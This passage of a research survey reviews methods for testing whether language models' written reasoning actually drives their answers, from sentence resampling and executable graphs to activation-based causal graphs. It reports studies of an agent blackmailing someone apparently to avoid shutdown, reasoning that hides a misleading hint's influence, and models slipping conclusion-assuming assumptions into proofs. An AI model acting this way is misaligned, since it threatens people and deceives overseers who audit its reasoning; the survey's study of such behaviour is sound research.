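The answer is 96 because the arithmetic is modulo 97, where subtracting 1 from 0 gives 96. To test a trained model, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number. If the new number is 50, a model that uses its written step will answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that ignores it will still answer 96.

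They also corrupted the training data, putting wrong numbers into some questions and some written steps but leaving the final answers correct. When about 1% of questions and 10% of steps contained an error, the models first learned to use the written step. Later in training, when the question and the step conflicted, the models spread their predictions almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Eventually they ignored the step and calculated from the question. When the error rates were swapped, the models kept using the step.

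This happens because training favors whichever route predicts the answer better. If the question predicts the answer correctly 99% of the time and the written step does so 90% of the time, a model does better by skipping the step. When the data contained no errors, both routes worked perfectly, and the models still used the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. When they made the question harder, the steps had to contain more errors before the models began to skip them.

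The same logic would explain why strong models disregard edited traces of short programs, since they can run those programs directly. It also suggests that models should depend more on their reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it. But the study used three-layer models that learn one kind of sum, and it didn't include reinforcement learning, a large part of how today's reasoning models are trained.

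### Graphs over single sentences

A more detailed reasoning graph has a node for each sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimated a sentence's importance by stopping the model just before that sentence and generating 100 new continuations. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, then compared the final answers with those reached when the original sentence was left in place.

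In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and it went on to get 419,430 and then the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, missed this because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across 20 solutions to 10 maths problems, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps generally mattered more than sentences that did calculations.

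To draw arrows between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence, so that later text could not draw on it directly, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this produced an arrow from the decision to check the figure of 20 to the sentence describing a conflict with 19, and another from there to the attempt to resolve it. Resampling also gives scores for pairs of sentences, but the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because resampling includes indirect effects, but the two methods would still give a reviewer noticeably different graphs of the same text.

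Resampling is also expensive. The average solution had 144 sentences, which means about 14,400 continuations. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one sentence at a time and calculates how probable the model finds the rest of the existing text, without generating anything new. It then fits an equation for each sentence t:

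average log-probability of sentence t = γₜ + Σₛ βₛₜ × (1 if sentence s is present, 0 if not)

The sum covers everything before sentence t, including parts of the question, and each β is the weight of an arrow. Suppose the conclusion "so the pill will cause falls" has an average log-probability of −0.2 per word. If removing "the pill causes dizziness" lowers this to −1.1, the arrow between them gets a weight of about 0.9. For 144 sentences and a short question, the method takes roughly 150 runs.

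Wei and colleagues checked the rankings by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of later text fell. A larger score means that the removed sentences had more influence. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for one 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 196 for the best version of the attention method. When the model ranked its own sentences, the score was 89, or 107 with a worked example in the prompt. The check favours AttriCoT, which measures the same kind of fall in probability, and it includes no random ranking for comparison. Still, the model's own rankings scored far lower, which is a reason to distrust a graph that a model draws of its own reasoning. Models also tend to approve of their own reasoning. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tries to offset this bias by having the model compare each stretch of reasoning with a version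 containing a planted error.

Deleting a sentence can make the text after it less probable even when the answer doesn't depend on that sentence. For example, deleting "the pill causes dizziness" could make "this leads to falls" improbable simply because "this" no longer refers to anything. If the model wrote new text instead, it might reach the same conclusion in other words.

### Steps that repeat or come back

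If a model's reasoning mentions dizziness twice, deleting either mention may not change the answer, while deleting both might reverse it. A method that removes one sentence at a time would then draw no arrow from either mention. An extended version of AttriCoT also removes some pairs, but it tries only 50 of the 1,225 pairs in a text with 50 units. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle such redundancy either.

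The same problem may affect the results for DeepSeek-R1. Fu and colleagues found that replacing its long draft with random text hardly changed its accuracy, but they left the visible reasoning in place. If the visible reasoning repeats the draft's conclusions, the draft could have produced the answer and still appear to have no effect. Replacing both at once would be a better test.

A model can also undo an experimenter's edit as it writes the rest of its reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and let the agent write the remaining steps afresh. The final answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of maths questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing global warming, and still gave nearly its original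 answer.

Khanzadeh calls this "Reasoning Theater" but also notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual view. An agent that finds and fixes an error in its reasoning may depend heavily on the corrected steps, yet it counts as unfaithful under this test. The numbers are also unclear, because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall rate on 30 audits, and figures of 92% and 96% could not both come from 30 cases.

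Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, handle this by removing an idea each time it reappears, until the reasoning never mentions it. They studied a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. In all four models tested, statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, and reasoning without them led to blackmail about as often. Yet a reader would naturally draw an arrow from those statements to the blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. With ordinary resampling, which allows ideas to return, every kind of sentence had seemed about equally important.

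### Edits the model would never have written

An edit may also fail because it doesn't fit where it is inserted. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. The rate of blackmail barely changed when they wrote the sentences themselves or took them from another model or another context. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

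Handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is. But the contrast may be partly due to content, because a sentence the model writes to express doubt may also commit it to a different plan. The difference was small in the text immediately around the insertion, where 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own changed the plan.

Unnatural edits can also mislead in the other direction. Fu and colleagues' random reasoning is so unlike normal text that some of the lost accuracy may come from confusing the model rather than from removing useful steps. The checklist edits by Somov and colleagues are less open to this objection because they change "true" to "false" in a format the model has just used. But the edited checklist may contradict the student's answer, which is still in the prompt, and without further instructions it isn't obvious that the model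 should follow the checklist.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Even if the answer changes to match every edit to the reasoning, the reasoning may omit what influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

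They then copied the opening of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times, repeating this with one more sentence each time. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence was an obvious mistake. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

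In these cases, the answer depends on the reasoning, so a graph of the reasoning could pass an edit test. But the graph would still have no node for the professor, and no edit to the written reasoning would reveal the omission. To find it, an auditor would have to remove the hint from the question and run the model again.

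## Systems that compute the answer from the graph

In the editing experiments, the models' answers often did not depend on their written reasoning, and having a program do the last step largely fixed this. Some systems are built that way from the start. The model writes a graph, and an ordinary program runs it to produce the answer. The answer then depends on the graph by construction, so researchers don't need an experiment to show that it does.

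In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a language model translates a question into code and a separate solver runs it. When the researchers removed the solver and had the model work out the answer itself, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 51 points. *Logic-LM* (2023) takes the same approach to logic problems and guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Strictly, the answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, but it then answers a different question.

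The guarantee also requires the system to compute every answer from the graph. Causal-Audit, the system by Lan and colleagues, does not meet this requirement, because it can use the model's own answer when confidence in the graph is low.

### A graph that a program can run

In the most developed recent version, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train small models to write an executable graph in place of free text. In one of their example problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. A graph for this problem could have four nodes:

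| Node | Type | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| april_clips | constant | 48 | 48 |
| two | constant | 2 | 2 |
| may_clips | operation | april_clips ÷ two | 24 |
| total | operation | april_clips + may_clips | 72 |

Each operation node specifies one of six operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers or remainders) and the earlier nodes it takes as inputs. The program calculates each node after its inputs and returns the value of the last one. If a reviewer changes the 2 to a 3, May's sales become 16 and the program returns 64.

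Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate reference graphs. GPT-4o wrote the ones for arithmetic, and the researchers kept a graph only if running it gave the known answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 16 graphs for each problem, a formula scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For arithmetic, the score has three parts:

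- A graph in the correct format earns 2 points, and any other output loses 2.
- A correct result earns 3 points. A result within 10% of the right answer earns 1, one within 20% earns half a point, and any other wrong result loses half a point. Graphs that don't run lose more.
- Each constant or calculated value that also appears in the reference graph earns 1 point.

If the graph in the table is the reference, a copy of it scores 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. If a model already has the answer, 72, and writes only 60 + 12, its graph scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A model that misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" gets 96 for May and 144 in total, and its graph scores 2 − 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. A graph made up to fit the answer therefore scores higher than a real attempt to solve the problem with one misreading. The researchers required every reference graph to end in an operation so that GPT-4o couldn't supply the answer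 as a constant, but 60 + 12 also meets that requirement.

The scoring would partly reward trained models for inventing graphs in this way, but this doesn't show that they do so. The points for matching values are the main safeguard, and removing them made no clear difference to accuracy in the one case the researchers tested (44.0% without them, 43.9% with them). Accuracy alone would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a model had learned to invent graphs.

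### Where graphs help accuracy and where they hurt it

The table gives average scores for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. "Free-text reinforcement learning" is the ordinary method, which rewards only a correct answer in the right format. On the two proof tasks, EntailmentBank and ProofWriter, a model scores only if the whole proof matches the reference.

| Task | Free-text reinforcement learning | Supervised chain of thought | Supervised graphs | Graphs with reinforcement learning |
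|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (modified school maths) | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| EntailmentBank (science proofs) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter (rule-based proofs) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. To make memorised answers useless, Senatorov and colleagues created GSM8K+, which redefines the four arithmetic operators in every problem and states the new definitions in the prompt. If "+" meant a + b − 2 and division kept its usual meaning, Natalia's total would be 70 instead of 72.

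On this test, a model that writes a graph only has to name the right operations, because the program applies the redefined operators, while a model that reasons in free text has to do the unfamiliar arithmetic itself. This difference could explain some of the gap between 0.35 and 0.08. The results on iGSM, which doesn't redefine the operators, are better evidence that graphs help.

On MATH, the graph method scored 0.19 and free-text reinforcement learning scored 0.61. The researchers attribute part of this gap to memorisation, which they tested for by placing another problem from the same dataset before each test problem. The added problem usually raises the probability the model assigns to the test problem's text, but it can lower it if the model has memorised that text. The probability fell on 45.9% of MATH problems for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose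 training data predate the benchmark. On GSM8K, the figures were 28.2% and 1.3%, and on GSM8K+ the probability never fell for any model.

Memorised solutions are mostly in words, so they could well help a model that reasons in words, but Gemma 2 2B's score still dropped from 0.34 to 0.12 even though it showed the least sign of having memorised MATH among the four trained models. Competition problems often take some exploring to find the right calculation, and the graph format doesn't allow it. For three of the four models, wrong operations or formulas caused most of the failures on MATH. The tool that Somov and colleagues tried caused a similar drop in performance on tables and code.

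Letting the model reason in free text before writing the graph would probably recover much of the accuracy, but the program that runs the graph would have no access to the reasoning that produced it.

### Agreement that training rewarded

In the second half of their paper, Senatorov and colleagues had each model state an answer after writing its graph, then compared that answer with the result of running the graph. For these experiments, they added a reward of 3 points if the stated answer was correct and another 3 if it matched the graph's result, whether or not that result was correct. High agreement after this training mainly shows that the training worked. Wang and colleagues point out that even without such a reward, reasoning that agrees with an answer may have been composed after the answer.

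The headline measure of agreement is also weaker than it looks, because it compares two accuracy figures. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's graphs were right 29.4% of the time and its stated answers 29.8%, but the stated answer matched the graph's result in only 69% of cases. In most of the other cases, both answers were presumably wrong but different from each other.

The researchers then ran the edit test from *Breaking the Chain*. They replaced a node or an operation in the graph and counted a success only if the stated answer matched the graph both before and after the edit. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 44% to 48% on iGSM, from 21% to 40% on MATH and from 49% to 52% on ProofWriter. The researchers conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after this training.

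The separate figures for MATH suggest otherwise:

| Model | Training | Matches before the edit | Matches after the edit | Matches both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | supervised only | 35% | 45% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | with reinforcement learning | 88% | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | supervised only | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | with reinforcement learning | 69% | 54% | 38% |

Nearly all the improvement is in agreement with the unedited graph, which training rewarded directly. Agreement with an edited graph rose by only about 2 points in each model, though Llama's fell slightly on iGSM. The stated answer still didn't follow the edit about half the time.

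When the program's result is the official answer, this failure can't affect it. The failure still matters to an auditor, because a model that gives the old answer after an edit may have another route to that answer, and could use it to reach an answer before writing the graph. Some of the failures may just be arithmetic errors.

On GSM8K+, the success rate was zero for every model. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. 42% of those answers matched the answers to the original GSM8K problems. Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model recalls memorised answers through a separate pathway.

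These figures would fit equally well if the model used its graph but ignored the new operator definitions. Redefining the operators leaves the correct graph unchanged, so a model that read its own graph and applied ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answer, about as often as its graph was right. The edit test could separate the two explanations if the researchers also scored the answers with ordinary arithmetic. After an edit, a model that was using its graph would give a new number, while one that was reciting would repeat the old one.

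### Writing a causal graph before the answer

The arrows in those graphs carry numbers between steps of a calculation. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) present CDCR-SFT, a method that trains models to write a causal DAG, reason over it in words, and then answer. They produced its 25,368 training examples from 6,357 distinct ones by shuffling the order of nodes and arrows.

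The questions come from CLadder, a benchmark of causal problems set in invented worlds. The extended 2025 version of the paper prints one in full. A husband may set an alarm, which affects both whether his wife sets it and whether it rings, and the wife's choice also affects the ringing. The question is whether the husband has a positive effect apart from his influence on his wife. If he doesn't set the alarm, she sets it 74% of the time. His own action raises the chance of ringing by 32 percentage points if she sets it and by 33 if she doesn't. Weighting these by how often she would set it without him gives

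0.74 × 0.32 + 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.32

so the answer is yes. The question states every causal link outright ("Husband has a direct effect on wife and alarm clock"), so the model can copy the graph from the prompt. A high score shows that it can calculate with a given graph, not that it can find the causes of anything.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples from the correct graph and a worked solution, and the researchers checked its yes-or-no answers. That check can miss bad reasoning. In this example, the worked solution from CLadder multiplies the wrong figures, which would give 0.44 instead of the reported 0.32, but the answer is yes either way.

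The next table compares the best of five prompting methods, training on questions and answers alone, and the full method. HaluEval tests models on pairs of factual and made-up material.

| Model | CLadder: prompting | CLadder: answers only | CLadder: full method | HaluEval: prompting | HaluEval: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
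| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% | 46.9% | 51.7% |

Llama's 95.3% slightly exceeds the 94.8% reported for humans. The comparison with answers-only training shows that the written intermediate steps help, but answers-only training leaves out both the graph and the worked calculation, so much of the gain may come from the calculation. The paper's claim that hallucinations fell by up to 11% is based on a comparison with the weakest of the five prompting methods. Llama gained 3.2 points over the strongest. Causal-Audit later scored higher on WIQA, the set of questions about science processes.

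For an audit, the main weakness of CDCR-SFT is that no program computes the answer from the DAG. The model writes the answer itself, with the question still in view, and could contradict its graph, as GPT-4o did in the story experiments. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the graphs, and the average grade for Llama's graphs rose from 8.5 to 9.6 out of 10, but they didn't test whether editing a graph changed the answer to match.

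### Hiding the question from the answer

Many problems don't reduce to a graph that a program can run. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar guarantee for ordinary reasoning text by blocking the direct path from question to answer.

Training uses normal examples, the same question with different reasoning that leads to a different answer, the same reasoning after a misleading hint ("An MIT professor believes the answer is…"), and the reasoning with the question deleted. In each case, the model learns to give the answer that the reasoning supports. Then, when the model writes its answer, a mask sets its attention to the question to zero, so the answer can draw on the question only through the reasoning. The answer options stay visible in multiple-choice tests. In true-or-false tests, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the reasoning alone may not identify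 the statement to be judged.

CASE had the best overall faithfulness score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, on average 37% above the strongest competitor, with similar accuracy. Some of this gain follows directly from the mask. One component of the score is how often the answer changes when the reasoning is replaced with dots. For Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, this rose from 4% to 64%. But because the mask hides the question, removing the reasoning leaves the model with little except the answer options, so many of its answers are bound to change.

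A more serious limit is that the mask doesn't confine the answer to the words of the reasoning. A model builds up internal states as it writes each word, and those states can carry information about the question that never appears in the text. The researchers acknowledge this and count such information as part of the reasoning, but a reviewer reads only the words and so can't take it into account.

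Their own tests suggest that the difference matters. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, they kept Llama's reasoning text fixed, swapped in a different question and checked whether the answer changed. With the usual 80% mask, it changed 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the untrained model. With the whole question masked, it changed 65% of the time. Random guessing would change at most half of the answers on average, so the question was probably still influencing the answer through the internal states. On the easy science questions, however, swapping the question almost never changed the answer.

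### What running the graph leaves open

Executing the graph shows how it led to the answer. But the model still chose the graph, and *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* acknowledges that this translation stage is "still opaque". In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote a chain in which Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India, and the solver ran it properly and reached the correct answer to a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great.

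Such errors can be invisible in the result. Suppose a rule allows a drug only for patients over 65, and the model encodes it as under 65. If the program checks only whether any patient could qualify, it returns yes for both versions. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 machine-written translations of logic problems that ran without error, and 260 of them gave the expected verdict but weren't equivalent to the reference. The researchers trained a language model to tell these from the correct translations, and it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could train it because a solver can prove whether two logical formulas are equivalent, but for most causal questions nobody has a reference graph to compare with.

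A model might also settle on an answer and then build a structure that yields it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. The models had to translate each problem into formal assumptions and write a proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Some prompts specified which conclusion to prove, whether or not it followed. When it didn't, the models mostly reported failure instead of distorting the assumptions to make it provable, which is evidence against the worry.

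The results were worse when the researchers had the models write the assumptions first and the proof in a separate step. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added new assumptions during the proof step, although the prompt had fixed the assumptions. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. A reader can catch this by comparing the two steps, and having a program do the second step would prevent it. DeepSeek-R1 instead made its mistakes in the first step. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", then adopted that reading. The proof was valid and the two steps agreed, so comparing them revealed no error.

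Finally, running a graph provides no evidence that its arrows are true of the world. In the clips problem, the arrow from April's sales to May's means that May's number is half of April's. If someone sets April's sales to 60, the program returns 30 for May and 90 in total. The arithmetic is correct, but the graph doesn't represent what causes people to buy clips, so the result isn't a prediction about Natalia's customers. They might buy fewer clips in May if they had already stocked up in April.

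A program can also compute answers from a graph that does make causal claims, but it will do so just as reliably when the graph is wrong. In the invented care-home example, a program with a graph that includes insomnia would correctly find that the pill has no effect on falls. If the model left insomnia out of the graph, the same program with the same records would report that the pill causes falls. A reviewer could check every step of either calculation and confirm that the answer follows from the graph. But if the model omitted insomnia because the doctor had mentioned suspecting the drug, no record of the execution would show that reason.

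## Graphs of the model's own behaviour and internals

Researchers can look for influences that running a graph would not reveal, such as the doctor's remark, by studying the model's behaviour or internals instead of what it writes about its reasoning. Two methods produce reasoning graphs this way. One infers a causal graph from the model's answers to many slightly different texts. The other infers it from activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each word.

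### A graph from rewritten symptoms

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' diagnosis task used 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions. The model first gave its own diagnoses, then read the descriptions in small batches and proposed concepts, such as fever, that distinguish migraine, sinusitis and influenza. It then labelled each concept in each description with the diagnoses that the concept supports, which allows eight labels, from none of the three to all of them.

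The researchers kept only concepts that pointed to some diagnoses but not others in more than a third of the descriptions. Headache, the paper's example, is missing from the final lists for all three models they tested, perhaps because it fits every diagnosis. The final list for Gemini 2 Flash was fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity.

The original descriptions don't cover every combination of symptoms, so the model also writes new descriptions. Suppose a patient writes, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light." The prompt might tell the model to make light sensitivity point less towards migraine and leave the other concepts unchanged. One possible rewrite is "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The model labels the new text, which is kept only if the target label changed in the intended direction and at most one or two other labels changed.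 If the rewrite fails, the model gets the reason and up to five more attempts. If it passes, it becomes the starting point for the next change. Each description goes through 11 rounds with one attempted change per concept, so Gemini's four concepts could yield up to 44 new texts from each original.

Finally, an algorithm called σ-CG infers a graph from the table of labels and verdicts. The graph can contain loops, since the model's reading of fever might influence its reading of fatigue and vice versa. The researchers fixed in advance that no arrow enters the text, no arrow leaves the verdict, and the text affects the verdict only through the concepts.

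Each rewrite is an experiment on the input, but the method makes little use of this because the algorithm works from the pooled table. A more direct test would count how often the verdict changed in rewrites that changed only light sensitivity. The acceptance rule also discards evidence about arrows between concepts. If removing fever changes the model's reading of three other symptoms, the rule rejects the rewrite, even though this is the result we would expect if there were arrows from fever to those symptoms.

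### How well the graph predicts the verdict

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well each verdict could be predicted from its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, because nobody has a correct graph of a model's reasoning to compare with. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the verdict from its parents, then from other sets of concepts. They repeated this on 2,096 film reviews, which the language models classified as positive or negative, and on pairs of replies to Reddit questions, from which the language models chose the better reply. Each Reddit question had its own graph. In each pair of figures, the first is the accuracy using the verdict's parents and the second is the average accuracy using other sets.

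| Task | Gemini 2 Flash | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.63, 0.56 |
| Film reviews | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Choosing a reply | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.64, 0.62 |

The parents did better in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. They also ranked among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of cases, compared with about 12% expected by chance.

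The average is easy to beat, however. The researchers excluded every set that contained all the parents plus other concepts, and those are the sets that could reveal a missing arrow. If the parents were the verdict's only direct causes, adding more concepts shouldn't improve the prediction. A second test included these larger sets, but only as part of an average lowered by many sets that predict poorly. A graph passes the comparison most easily when it makes every concept a parent of the verdict, because every other set then lacks at least one parent.

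Good prediction is also evidence only of association. A mention of dizziness could predict a "yes" that depended on the doctor's remark instead.

On diagnosis, the parents predicted at most two-thirds of the verdicts, compared with a third for guessing. Either the statistical model was too simple to capture how the symptoms combine, or the verdicts depended on something outside the list of concepts.

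### Influences outside the named concepts

The graph can't show which, because the researchers assumed from the start that the text affects the verdict only through the chosen concepts. Suppose a patient adds, "My sister thinks it's sinusitis," and the model tends to agree with the sister. The graph will omit this influence unless someone has made the sister's opinion a concept. An auditor could test for it by collecting texts with identical concept labels, adding the sister's remark to half of them, and checking whether the verdicts differ between the two halves.

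In the Reddit task, swapping the order of the two replies changed the model's choice in over 30% of cases. Order may work partly through the concepts, if a reply seems clearer when it comes first, but the graph doesn't show that order matters. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, which stops order from distorting the graph but also removes a major influence on the model's choices from the record.

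Another difficulty is that the model under study labels its own concepts, and the labels refer to the diagnoses. It may label light sensitivity as supporting migraine because it has already chosen migraine. The diagnosis would then cause the label, but the algorithm can't return an arrow in that direction because the researchers forbade it. They acknowledge that self-labelling can introduce errors and suggest human audits or a second model. Labels that recorded only whether a symptom is present would also help.

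The problem is worse for film reviews, where all three models listed "enjoyment" as a concept and GPT-OSS added "recommendation" and "overall quality". An arrow from "overall quality" to "positive" nearly restates the verdict.

As the number of rewritten texts grew, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for GPT-OSS still varied slightly. A stable graph could still have all these faults, because more rewrites by the same procedure would reproduce them.

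### A graph of features inside GPT-2

Building graphs from a model's activations avoids self-labelling. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) recorded activations halfway through GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers as it processed questions from three reasoning benchmarks. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. For each question, 13 of the 256 features were active. They then fitted equations expressing each of the 64 most frequently active features as a weighted sum of others, with a penalty for loops. This produced one DAG per benchmark, each with between 226 and 260 arrows.

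A test of the graphs compared features with many outgoing arrows against features chosen at random. Each feature was set to zero, and the average change in the features it points to was measured. The ratio of the change for a feature with many arrows to the change for a random one averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both features were random.

These interventions took place in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. If the equations predict feature j by summing cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ over the other features i, setting cᵢ to zero changes the prediction by exactly cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ. The measured effect is therefore the arrow's strength multiplied by the activity of feature i, and it would be the same whether or not feature i influenced feature j in GPT-2.

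The comparison is also lopsided because many random features have no outgoing arrows. Their effect is zero by definition, so only a cap of 10 limits the ratio. If half the ratios hit the cap and the rest averaged 1.3, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap and suggest choosing random features with at least one outgoing arrow.

A deeper problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. GPT-2 computes its layers in order, and each layer depends only on earlier ones, so no feature in the graph can cause another. The arrows must reflect common causes, namely the question and the earlier layers. Setting a feature to zero in the real network would affect only later layers, which the graph doesn't cover. The graph also has no node for the answer.

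GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019 and has 355 million parameters. The paper doesn't report whether the model could answer the benchmark questions, so it is unclear how much reasoning there was to graph. The study also doesn't show whether the method would find anything useful in a model that solves such problems, or in one whose reasoning spans many layers and thousands of written words. The researchers recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence.

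### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one graph might pass even a better experiment on the real network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either condition is true.

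The researchers first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input, replacing the values of the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result with their values from another input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

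As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit method found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Experiments can distinguish between the graphs in a Markov equivalence class, but here rival explanations still passed even though the researchers could set every neuron by hand. Some of these rivals are harmless, because a network can contain two routes to the right answer. Both routes will then pass the deletion test, and a full account would list both. Two incompatible readings of the same neurons are harder to accept.

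Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a model's behaviour may be good enough. Such an explanation would probably satisfy the hospital that wants to know how a model will answer its next ten thousand questions. It is less satisfactory for a reviewer who objects to one step, because a rival explanation may not contain that step.

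### Which neurons turn Scar into Simba

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ greatly from language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined the same question in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a larger model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference.

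Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind, in which the model has to find an intermediate answer (Simba) before the final one (Scar), and tested each model on those it could answer. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

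Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, and he identified the separate subsets from the models' scores without checking the text the models would generate.

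A second experiment shows how a group of neurons can get the wrong label. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, with no sign that they carry information about any particular city. Labelling them "capital of France" in a graph would therefore be wrong, even though the label would pass the usual comparison with random neurons.

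*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar problem across six tasks and five models. For circuits made of large components, deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as deleting another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but less consistent within it.

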